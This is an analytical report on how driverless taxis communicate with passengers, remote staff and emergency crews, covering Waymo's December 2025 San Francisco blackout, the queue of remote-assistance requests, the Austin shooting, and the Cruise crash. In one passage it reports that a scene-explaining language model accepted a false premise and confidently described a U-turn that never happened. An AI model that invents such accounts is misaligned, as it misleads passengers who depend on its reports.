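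Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when a car should speak to its passengers, asked people after each event whether they trusted the car's decision to speak or stay silent, whether that decision was appropriate, whether it interrupted them and whether it helped them understand the event. Such questions are quick, and asking them after every event shows how trust changes during a ride. But trust in a car's announcements is different from trust in its steering, and *Remotely seeing is believing* warns that researchers have to define which dimension of trust they are measuring before they can quantify it.

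Behaviour gives a second measure. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, exposed 38 people in a simulated Level 3 car to two failures while they were busy with another task. In one, the turn signals disappeared from the displays without an alert, and in the other, a ransomware message appeared on the screen. People took over and stopped their other task more often after the ransomware. This could mean that they trusted the car less, but some may never have noticed the missing signals, so failing to take over does not necessarily show trust.

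Passengers cannot take over driving, so researchers would have to watch for other actions, such as asking the car to stop, calling support, getting out or refusing to ride again. By June 2026, Slade had used Waymo only once since his ride.

Neither kind of measure shows calibration by itself, because a researcher also has to know whether trust was justified at that moment. Suppose passengers face 100 worrying events. In 80 the car is handling the problem and they should stay put, and in the other 20 it is not and they should call for help.

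| Message (illustrative) | Stay put when the car is coping, out of 80 | Stay put when it is not, out of 20 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Soothing, whatever has happened | 78 | 19 | 79 |
| Specific to the problem | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The soothing message would score highest on a trust questionnaire, since passengers rely on the car in 97 out of 100 events. It produces more right decisions than silence, but it also nearly doubles the number of passengers who sit still when they should be calling for help. An average across all events would not show this increase, so researchers need to report safe and unsafe events separately.

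The timing of trust measurements also matters, because a single questionnaire at the end of a ride would miss a passenger who trusted the car too much before the failure and too little after it. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) treats trust calibration as a process and tracks trust through error-free driving, takeover requests and malfunctions in two simulator studies.

### The case for a spoken assistant

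A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could solve some of the communication problems that passengers faced in Wuhan. It could answer passengers in 100 cars at the same time, so they wouldn't have to queue for a small support team. It could also answer questions that a fixed message leaves open, such as whether the door is unlocked or how to describe the car's position to the police. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that designers have paid little attention to explanations that start from the passenger's question.

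Prototypes already link what a camera detects to what a voice says. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving*, built a system that detects risky driving on the road and sends a log of it to a language model, which comments in a tone the user has chosen, such as neutral, humorous or analytical. They call the approach promising for safety and trust. The prototype shows that such speech is feasible, but not that it helps anyone decide what to do. The system would also need to turn off the humorous tone in a real emergency.

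Developers have begun to test how assistants respond to dangerous requests. Under the criteria in *LoCar* (2026), an assistant passes if it refuses or gently calms the user by explaining the traffic or encouraging patience. It fails if it sympathises with aggressive driving or suggests illegal manoeuvres. Such a test could usefully include a frightened passenger who shouts at the car to drive around a police cordon.

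### The case against

Riders in Wuhan received false reassurance from a plain line of text and from human agents. A language model could give false reassurance more persuasively. If it responds to fear in a passenger's voice but can't access the car's fault reports or the recovery crew's location, it can only offer comfort without information, like the soothing message in the table above.

Models can also generate fluent explanations that are wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked misleading questions of a model that explains driving scenes. In one case, they asked why a car was making a U-turn when it was actually going straight along a highway. The model did not correct the mistake and answered that the lane was empty, "allowing it to change direction safely and efficiently". A passenger who is disoriented or cannot see well might ask a similarly mistaken question and get a confident account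 of something that never happened.

Such mistakes also affect how passengers judge the car. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), 232 people judged a simulated automated car whose explanations were sometimes wrong. The errors lowered their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanations and their confidence in the car's ability. They also rated the driving as worse, even though it was identical. The effect was stronger when the error was severe or the potential harm greater, which fits the harm claim, at least for trust.

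Whether those passengers were mistaken depends on which software produces the car's explanations, and they have no way to tell. If the driving software produces them, a wrong explanation is good evidence that the car has misinterpreted the road. A wrong explanation from a separate language model is only weak evidence about the driving, so passengers who lose confidence in the car because of it are mistaken.

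An assistant that adapts to emotion must first detect it, and the evidence that it can is discouraging. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) provoked surprise, confusion and frustration in a simulator, and participants' faces and survey answers confirmed it. But the events were not dangerous, and the researchers have yet to build the real-time detector they plan. They also expect to need new algorithms for passengers whose lowered heads partly hide their faces, which would include the many taxi passengers who spend the ride looking down at a phone.

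Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a passenger who doesn't answer may be asleep, ill or wearing headphones. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

A wrong guess about what a passenger wants matters more if the car acts on it. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) presents a system that infers those wishes and adjusts the driving to match. The system's developers warn that a wrong inference could have serious consequences in an emergency, and they restrict its use to research.

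Delay is a simpler objection. A model that took two seconds to compose a reply and five to speak it would use up about a third of the 20 seconds Slade's ride was out of control. A recorded instruction can start immediately. A model in a distant data centre may also be unreachable if the fault that stopped the car has cut the car's connection.

Conversation can also distract passengers from the most important instruction. Shuttle passengers wanted short messages, and a person listening to an apology may miss the instruction to keep the door closed. The car could largely avoid this risk by playing a short, tested instruction first and letting the model answer questions afterwards. The model could use only facts that the car or its operator has confirmed, and tell passengers when it has no confirmed answer. Questions about leaving the car in traffic could go to a person if one is free.

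Lim's final experiment is relevant to this choice because it compared static messages, standard AI responses and responses she redesigned with passengers' help. The abstract does not report how the three performed. To settle the matter, some trials would have to include a fault that the assistant has no information about. Ratings alone could favor whichever version was most soothing, so the researchers would have to record whether passengers stayed, left or called for help when they should have.

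## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the overloaded remote staff

A small group of remote employees helps a driverless taxi company's whole fleet. During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than those employees could respond, while the city's dispatchers were trying to reach the company by phone.

### What remote staff do

Remote assistance usually starts with the car. Suppose a Waymo car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. The exchange has up to five steps:

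1. The car stops, as it would at a four-way stop.
2. If the software is unsure whether to go, it sends the remote staff a request for confirmation.
3. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free employee with the right training for that kind of question.
4. The employee looks at the scene and answers.
5. The software checks the answer against what the sensors now detect, and follows or rejects it.

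The employee then returns to a pool and may next help a car in another city. Waymo described this system in a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with six other companies' replies in a file that opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Staff also check whether a cabin is empty or clean, and suggest paths around obstacles. At Motional, another driverless car company, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote exchanges in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, because the software got better at avoiding them.

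A slow answer from remote staff usually does little harm because, according to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. But a car that has requested confirmation at a dark traffic light waits at the junction until staff reach its request in the queue and answer it.

Companies mostly avoid remote driving because of the delay in the connection. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver's steering depends on video from the car reaching the driver and the command travelling back, which takes about half a second from abroad. A car at 50 km/h covers seven metres in that time. The same delay matters little when a stationary car needs only a yes or no. Remote driving also gives hackers a way to take over the steering, and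 it occupies one employee per car.

Some companies make exceptions at very low speeds. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take control of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. For fast roads, Waymo has a tool that prompts a car stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

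### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. None would disclose how often its staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo argued that the number of requests means little because most resolve themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors. If most requests do resolve themselves, that is a reason to also publish the share that need an answer. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether a company has enough staff.

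Waymo disclosed that, two months after the blackout, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. KQED reported that the company "employs" 70, but keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or about 294 people at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The 70 on duty also include the Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who handle collisions and talk to the police, so not all 70 would have been free to answer questions about traffic lights.

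Waymo declined to give Markey a ratio of staff to vehicles, but its figures imply roughly one person on duty for every 43 cars in the fleet. That ratio is not alarming in itself, because each exchange takes only seconds.

Much of Markey's criticism concerned where the remote staff work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, and their connection to the cars is slower. The extra tenth of a second probably mattered little during the blackout, when cars waited minutes for an answer. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the location of staff "had no implications" for the outage.

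A company that hurries its remote staff to shorten a queue may get more wrong answers, which can be worse than late ones. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote employee gave the car incorrect information. The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice, but in this case it did not.

Markey (2026) accepts that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be a useful backup. He asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to investigate their use, and his office said he was preparing legislation on the location and qualifications of staff, connection delays and reporting.

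### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The blackout followed a fire at an electricity substation and cut power to nearly a third of the city. The filings by the city and Waymo give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights have already failed; Waymo's cars cross the dark junctions without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
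| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's line for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way | SFMTA |
| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks a later crew | SFMTA |
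| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about automated vehicles than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo published *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation from remote staff had led to a backlog, which delayed answers and contributed to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet.

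The backlog can't explain every problem, because a Waymo car was in the firefighters' way at the substation more than two and a half hours before the surge began, and dispatchers needed the telephone line about two hours before the surge. Waymo has not explained what stopped the car at the substation.

Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the line, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, a third of the total, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. Some of the short calls may have been unsuccessful, since a dispatcher may have given up and tried again. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

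The line had also failed on 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Those calls averaged 7.6 minutes, longer than the calls during the blackout, so the unusual size of the power failure does not fully explain the city's trouble in reaching Waymo.

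### The ambulance and the two fires

SFMTA identified three cases in which Waymo's cars interfered with the fire department's work, and communication failed differently in each.

At the substation, the first crew had to move the car to make room for the units behind it. The filing mentions no attempt to call Waymo. Moving the car by hand was probably quicker than calling, but it took firefighters away from the fire that had caused the blackout.

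The ambulance was heading for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. City staff called Waymo at 5.28 pm, 14 minutes after the ambulance set out, and asked the company to move the car. At 5.55 pm they called again to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Waymo seems to have understood the first request, because the city was already expecting a field team by the second call. Waymo then had to send people through jammed streets to a car that nobody could drive remotely, a problem that answering the phone faster would not have solved.

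This case is also the best evidence from the blackout for the claim that each failed exchange does more harm in an emergency. The same car blocking a delivery van for 40 minutes would have been only a nuisance. But SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient, so the medical effect of the delay is unknown.

The first fire crew arrived near Grant Avenue within four minutes, but a Waymo car fully blocked the street when another unit tried to follow. The city had already sent driverless car companies two electronic messages asking them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5.43 pm, was on hold by 5.45 and was still on hold at 5.53, 21 minutes after the city's first message.

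SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power failure. Drivers of ordinary cars also struggled with the dark junctions. About a quarter of the city's 42 incident reports mention more than one automated vehicle, and seven mention blocked transit vehicles.

### Why 1,593 stops does not mean 1,593 cars

Waymo at first refused to say how many of its cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company's lawyer cited trade secrets at a state conference on 9 January 2026, drawing some sceptical laughter from the audience. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily released the figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and together logged 1,593 stoppage events.

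The figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, and one car can stop several times. Waymo had 829 cars in the area, so the average was 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have had none and others many. KQED and SFCTA, in its summary of the March hearing, both incorrectly reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

A stoppage event is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that its count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it would have to review each case to be sure the car needed help. That would make the count too high as a measure of failed exchanges, but it also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes.

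The two totals put a rough ceiling on how often the cars got stuck at dark signals. If all 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had happened there, they would have affected at most about 23% of the 7,000 crossings. Waymo says some happened elsewhere, so the true share must be lower. We still can't test the frequency claim this way, because Waymo has not released a matching figure for dark signals on an ordinary day.

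More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but that percentage doesn't measure how long the cars waited. Even if every stop had lasted only the minimum two minutes, the cars would have been stationary for a total of 53 hours. The commission asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo didn't answer in its filing. The city can't see the detailed reports that Waymo gives the state, because the company claims they are confidential.

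The remaining stops ended with someone fetching the car, and the sources differ slightly on how many there were. SFMTA calculated "as many as 64" from the percentage. SFCTA gives at least 63, including at least two that first responders handled. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. If the 62 don't include those two, the total is 64, which is just over 4% of the stops, but Waymo said that fewer than 4% needed retrieval. That discrepancy is trivial. A more important one is that the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of only two.

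### How a queue outgrows its staff

Waymo does not publish how often its vehicles request help or how long each answer takes, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose 70 staff can each handle one request a minute, and that 50 requests normally arrive each minute but 80 do during a blackout.

The backlog then grows by 10 requests a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 600 ÷ 70 minutes, or nearly nine minutes, although demand exceeds capacity by only a seventh. When the rate falls back to 50, staff reduce the backlog by 20 a minute and need another half-hour to clear it, during which waiting cars can still block streets.

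Average demand would not have revealed the overload. If requests arrive at 80 a minute for one hour and 50 a minute for the other 23, the average for the day is 51 a minute, well below the 70 that staff can handle. Staffing with a margin over the average works on most days, when the cars' problems are unrelated. If an average of 50 unrelated requests arrive each minute, the number exceeds 70 by chance in only about three minutes out of every thousand, and staff catch up almost at once.

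In a blackout, the cars' requests for help from remote staff share a cause, so demand stays high until the power returns or the cars leave the road. A larger fleet makes demand from unrelated requests more predictable, but it doesn't spread out requests with a common cause, and adding cars in the same city makes the surge bigger.

In a real blackout, the backlog in the example could not grow without limit, because a waiting car sends few new requests and the arrival rate would fall as more cars got stuck. The assumed surge is also probably too large for San Francisco alone. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place within three hours and each had produced one request, there would have been only about 39 requests a minute, which seventy staff could have handled if each answered one a minute. For a backlog to form, staff must have been busy with other cities or taken longer than a minute per request,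 or only some of them can have been qualified to answer.

Poor management of the queue could also explain the delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested soon after the blackout that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also noted that some of the stranded taxis were blocking one another. Answering the third car in a line achieves nothing if the first is still waiting, so a system that treats each car separately can waste its staff's time. He also suggested that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did knock out cellular networks. A Waymo spokesperson said two days after the blackout that its effect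 on local connectivity had contributed to the delays, but the company's later accounts attribute them only to the surge in requests.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. His assessment is fair with respect to the driving, but the software also determined when a car requested confirmation and how long it waited, so Waymo could have prevented the queue either by adding staff or by changing the software.

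A Level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it merely pauses in a live traffic lane until a remote employee answers, when a human driver would not pause there. On that reading, the employee has taken over part of a Level 3 driver's duty while being responsible for many cars at once.

### Waymo's remedies and the city's reply

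In its January filing, Waymo argued that the outage had posed a "novel challenge" and raised no safety issue that the state commission needed to address in its current rule-making. Dark traffic signals had jammed the whole city, and officials had told residents to stay at home. Waymo's tone had changed by the March hearing, where Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening".

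Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they need. An internal alert now sounds when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company also says it has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, given emergency-line staff more training, and introduced a triage system that handles the most urgent problems first.

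The table extends the earlier example to compare some of these changes over an hour-long surge.

| Change (illustrative) | Requests per minute | Staff can clear per minute | Backlog after an hour | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 600 | 8.6 minutes |
| Seven more staff | 80 | 77 | 180 | 2.3 minutes |
| A quarter fewer requests | 60 | 70 | None | Under two minutes |
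| Each answer takes 10 seconds longer | 80 | 60 | 1,200 | 20 minutes |

Reducing requests looks like the best remedy, because it still works when the fleet grows and doesn't require calling in staff at short notice. But Waymo required the confirmations so that its cars wouldn't enter a junction at the wrong moment, and with fewer of them the software has to decide more often by itself. The company says that its 7,000 crossings passed without incident. If so, a standard statistical rule puts the true incident rate at probably below about 1 in 2,300. Staff confirmed some of those crossings, however, so the record doesn't show how safe the cars are without confirmation.

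An early alert shortens the surge. In the example, if Waymo took its cars off the road after 15 minutes, the backlog would reach only 150 and the longest wait would be about two minutes. On 20 December, the suspension came 55 minutes after requests rose. Even then, cars had to cross dark junctions on their way back to the depots unless they parked first, which may be one reason reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

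Triage can protect the people for whom waiting is most dangerous, although it does not shorten the queue. Suppose 4 of the 80 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an emergency crew. Staff could answer those at once, and everyone else would wait about nine minutes instead of eight and a half. But staff would have to identify those four requests. A car's software may not recognize that the vehicle behind it is an ambulance on a call. The dispatcher on the telephone knows this, so triage depends on someone answering the telephone promptly.

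Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey that it uses another approach. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when they become overloaded, makes fewer taxis available to riders. This limits demand before a queue forms, but it can't help cars that are already stuck.

City officials were not satisfied. At the hearing, Cooper could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. According to SFCTA, the company also would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, contrasted the dispatcher's wait with the 30 seconds that state law would soon allow. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance".

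SFMTA was more concerned with what a larger fleet might do in an earthquake than with exactly how much trouble the cars had caused in December. In an earthquake, broken gas pipes could start fires and people might need to evacuate. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the city, and public data on the number, length and location of stops. The request for data seems the hardest to refuse, because only Waymo and the state can see the figures behind Waymo's claim that it has fixed the problem.

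### Stranded again in July 2026

The next large test came on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service.

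Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF, unplanned road closures. It said it had worked with the city's emergency centre and that its roadside crews had moved quickly. But one driver who spent two hours in the traffic described people getting out of their cars to shout at taxis with nobody in them.

Koopman named two ways the remote staff could have failed. A car without a connection can't get help, and a few dozen staff can't free 100 stuck cars at the same time. Nobody has shown which mattered more that night. The answer affects the remedy, because adding staff wouldn't help cars without a connection.

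Most of the traffic lights in the Presidio presumably had power, so Waymo's changes for dark signals would have made little difference. The event tested Waymo's more general measures, such as surge staff, triage and roadside crews, and they did not prevent a mass stranding. Human drivers were stuck for hours too, and we can't tell whether the staff responded better than in December, because no one has published the number of requests or the time that dispatchers spent on hold.

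Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state later that month to request tougher rules (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*). According to EVwire, he wanted companies to prove through tests and exercises, before deploying their cars, that they could cope with a major event. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's expanded service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

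### Taking cars off the road before a storm

Waymo's response to two storms in November 2026 is the clearest sign of a change. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Five days later, with more storms forecast, the company stopped all service in the city from 4 am. Lurie said the city appreciated the decision (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

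In December 2025, Waymo suspended its service almost six hours after the first traffic lights failed. By late November 2026, it was suspending service before the trouble started. This improves safety because cars parked in a depot can't block an ambulance or send requests to remote staff, although riders lose their transport in the worst weather.

Waymo avoided the surge, so this is not evidence that its remote staff can now handle one. The approach also needs a forecast, and a substation fire or an earthquake happens without warning. Hundreds of cars may already be on the streets, some with passengers, when the traffic signals and the phone network fail.

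## Driverless cars at fires, crashes and police scenes

Driverless cars also get in the way of emergency crews on ordinary days, when the traffic lights work and remote staff have time to answer. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues told the state commission in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference between the start of 2023 and 7 August. Some cars blocked fire stations or crews on their way to a call. Others drove into emergency scenes, or hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment.

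### Four ways to move a stopped car

San Francisco firefighters try up to four things, in the order that SFMTA gives:

1. Hand signals: a firefighter walks up to the car and waves it forward or back. The software has to notice the firefighter, recognise someone whose orders override the traffic lights and work out where the wave points. If the car stays still, the firefighter can't tell which of these went wrong, or whether the car is about to move.
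2. The exterior speaker and microphone: the firefighter asks the company's staff to move the car. Somebody has to answer, hear the request over sirens and engines, and make sense of a scene through the car's cameras. In a review of sample incidents, Cruise and Waymo both cited errors by their remote advisers.
3. A remote attempt: staff suggest a path, and the software accepts or rejects it. This fails if the car has lost its connection, or if the only way out involves something the software will not do, such as mounting a pavement.
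4. Driving it by hand: the company releases control and the firefighter gets in. Somebody has to leave the emergency to do this, and the car needs a steering wheel. Zoox's purpose-built taxis don't have one, and NHTSA has cleared the company to deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year for two years, according to Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*.

A firefighter's wave is usually enough to direct a human driver. Eye contact shows that the driver is paying attention, and a nod confirms the message. If the driver starts to turn the wrong way, the firefighter points again, which takes a second or two. One person sees the signal, understands it and moves the car. In a driverless car, software and remote staff share these jobs, and every exchange between them can fail or add a delay. Some human drivers panic or refuse to move, but they risk a fine, which was $490 in California in 2023.

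Officers directing traffic may be unable to complete the first step. Nicholson and colleagues point out that they cannot safely leave a junction to talk to remote staff about one car.

After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking emergency crews, as body camera video shows (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

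### The ambulance in Austin

The first 911 call about a shooting near Buford's, a bar in the nightlife district of Austin, Texas, came at 1.58 am on 1 March 2026. The gunman killed three people and injured 15. He also died. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to find another route, according to The Austin Chronicle.

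A bystander's video shows the Waymo robotaxi inching forward as a police car pulls up behind it. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), an officer gets out to talk to the company through the car's speaker and, after at least a minute, the car drives into a parking garage. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that police officials later said an officer had driven the car out of the way, which took a few minutes.

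Both accounts may be right. Natario reports in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) that an officer got into the car and told the remote operator that it needed to move. A bystander might not have noticed the officer taking over the driving. The difference matters because in one version remote staff solved the problem, and in the other a police officer had to do it during a mass shooting.

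The people at the scene knew that there were gunshot victims nearby, which street the ambulance needed and that the car was in its way. Waymo gave officials its detailed account in confidence, so the public does not know how much of this the car's software had registered. The car was on its way to collect a rider near the shooting. City staff expect companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency by marking the area as off limits, but Waymo was slow to do this and marked off a much smaller area. An instruction to stay away could have prevented the blockage, but it did not reach the car in time, so the officer had to rely on the speaker and the steering wheel to deal with the car.

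Hand signals failed more clearly a few minutes later. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars had queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances behind them. Firefighters and police waved the cars south for several minutes without success, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff.

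William White, a police lieutenant, told a public meeting that automated vehicles comply more with traffic signals than with officers. That can't fully explain what happened at Guadalupe, because the light presumably turned green for the cars during those cycles and they still didn't go. The software may have kept the cars stopped because of the flashing lights and the people in the road, or the first car may have blocked the others, since one car that misses a gesture can stop every car behind it in a single line of traffic.

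A spokesperson for the ambulance service said there had been no significant impact on patient care, but was referring only to the one ambulance on Nueces Street, not to the crews held up at Guadalupe. The crews at Guadalupe could see at once that their signals had failed, so they lost time correcting the failure rather than discovering it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to attend the April public meeting, saying it had already answered officials' questions. At the meeting, a fire department chief described another case. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

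### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Unlike the car in Austin, which needed to move, this one needed to stay where it was. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) includes the crash among its cases.

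In a recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and had therefore tried to pull out of traffic. Other road users usually want a damaged car to clear the lane, but here moving endangered the woman underneath, whom the software did not take into account.

Anyone close enough to see the woman under the car would have known that it must not move, but would have had no quick way to tell it. With a human driver, they could have shouted or banged on the bonnet. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds, which is too little time to reach remote staff. A human driver who had just hit someone would know that the person might be under the car, and most would get out and look, although in this case a human driver had hit the woman first and fled.

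A cautious rule would have protected her better than a faster communication channel. After a collision that might involve a person, the car could stay still until somebody confirms that nobody is underneath. The rule would have to cover collisions that the software believes are harmless, because the software misclassified this one. Waiting for confirmation would have blocked a lane, which is minor compared with the harm to her.

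Communication between the company and its regulators also failed afterwards. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging when it showed it to officials. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to try to influence NHTSA's inquiry and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, according to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025). Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors closed the taxi service. Regulators depend on a company's recordings to learn what a driverless car did, so withholding part of a recording can delay fixing a dangerous fault.

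### Eleven cases of cars that stopped badly

Both incidents are among the 11 cases that Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues compiled in *When Stopping Fails* (June 2026). They argue that a stopped car can block traffic, delay an ambulance or give firefighters extra work, even though the industry treats stopping as the safe response to uncertainty because it lowers the risk of a collision.

Tandon and colleagues sort the failures by the part of the driving software they blame. They blame perception, which detects and identifies what is around the car, when cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. They blame planning, which chooses what to do and where to go, for a group of cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather but partly blocked traffic. Control normally means carrying out the plan through the steering and brakes. They use this category for about ten taxis that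 stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

Seven of the 11 cases carry two labels. Counting every label, control appears seven times, planning six and perception five. These counts are weak evidence of which fault is most common, because of how Tandon and colleagues chose the cases. They drew on news reports, city documents and public hearings, and describe no systematic search. They looked for cases in which stopping had caused a problem, so a car that avoided a crash by stopping would not appear. Five of the 11 cases come from one California Assembly hearing in April 2024. One case concerns a food delivery robot, and others summarise complaints about many separate stops. The researchers accept that the sample is small and incomplete. They say they aimed to make it representative, but nothing in their method ensures that.

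They also had to assign the labels without the companies' data. The "Control" label includes a car that drove at night with its headlights off, though that is not really a fault in steering or braking. No label covers unanswered phone calls, which were the main obstacle for San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout.

The Cruise crash fits the argument poorly. Tandon and colleagues write that the car's sudden stop caused more harm, but the dragging happened because the car moved again, which shows that leaving a stop can be worse than staying stopped. Their general point still holds despite these weaknesses, because the Austin case is a clear example of stopping being unsafe, and one example is enough to show that stopping is not always safe.

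Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, identifies a related gap in regulation. The rules require a car that can no longer drive to seek a minimal risk condition, but don't specify how it should leave that condition. Somebody has to check the car's health and decide whether to leave it on the hard shoulder, return it to traffic or let it limp to a better place. Brettin thinks software could do some of this work, but expects outside assistance to be indispensable at least while companies build up their fleets. At a fire, the nearest person outside the car who can help may be a firefighter who is needed elsewhere.

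### Gestures, cones and the question of authority

Researchers have made good progress on recognising standard gestures. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that identified the signals of authorised traffic controllers almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.625 seconds. That is fast enough to be useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. But the test took place under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. It is unclear how well such systems work in smoke or bad weather, or when a fire engine partly hides the officer.

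To follow a person's gesture, the software must notice the person, judge whether they have authority, work out whether the gesture is meant for this car, and read the gesture. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and the car would get about one signal in nine wrong.

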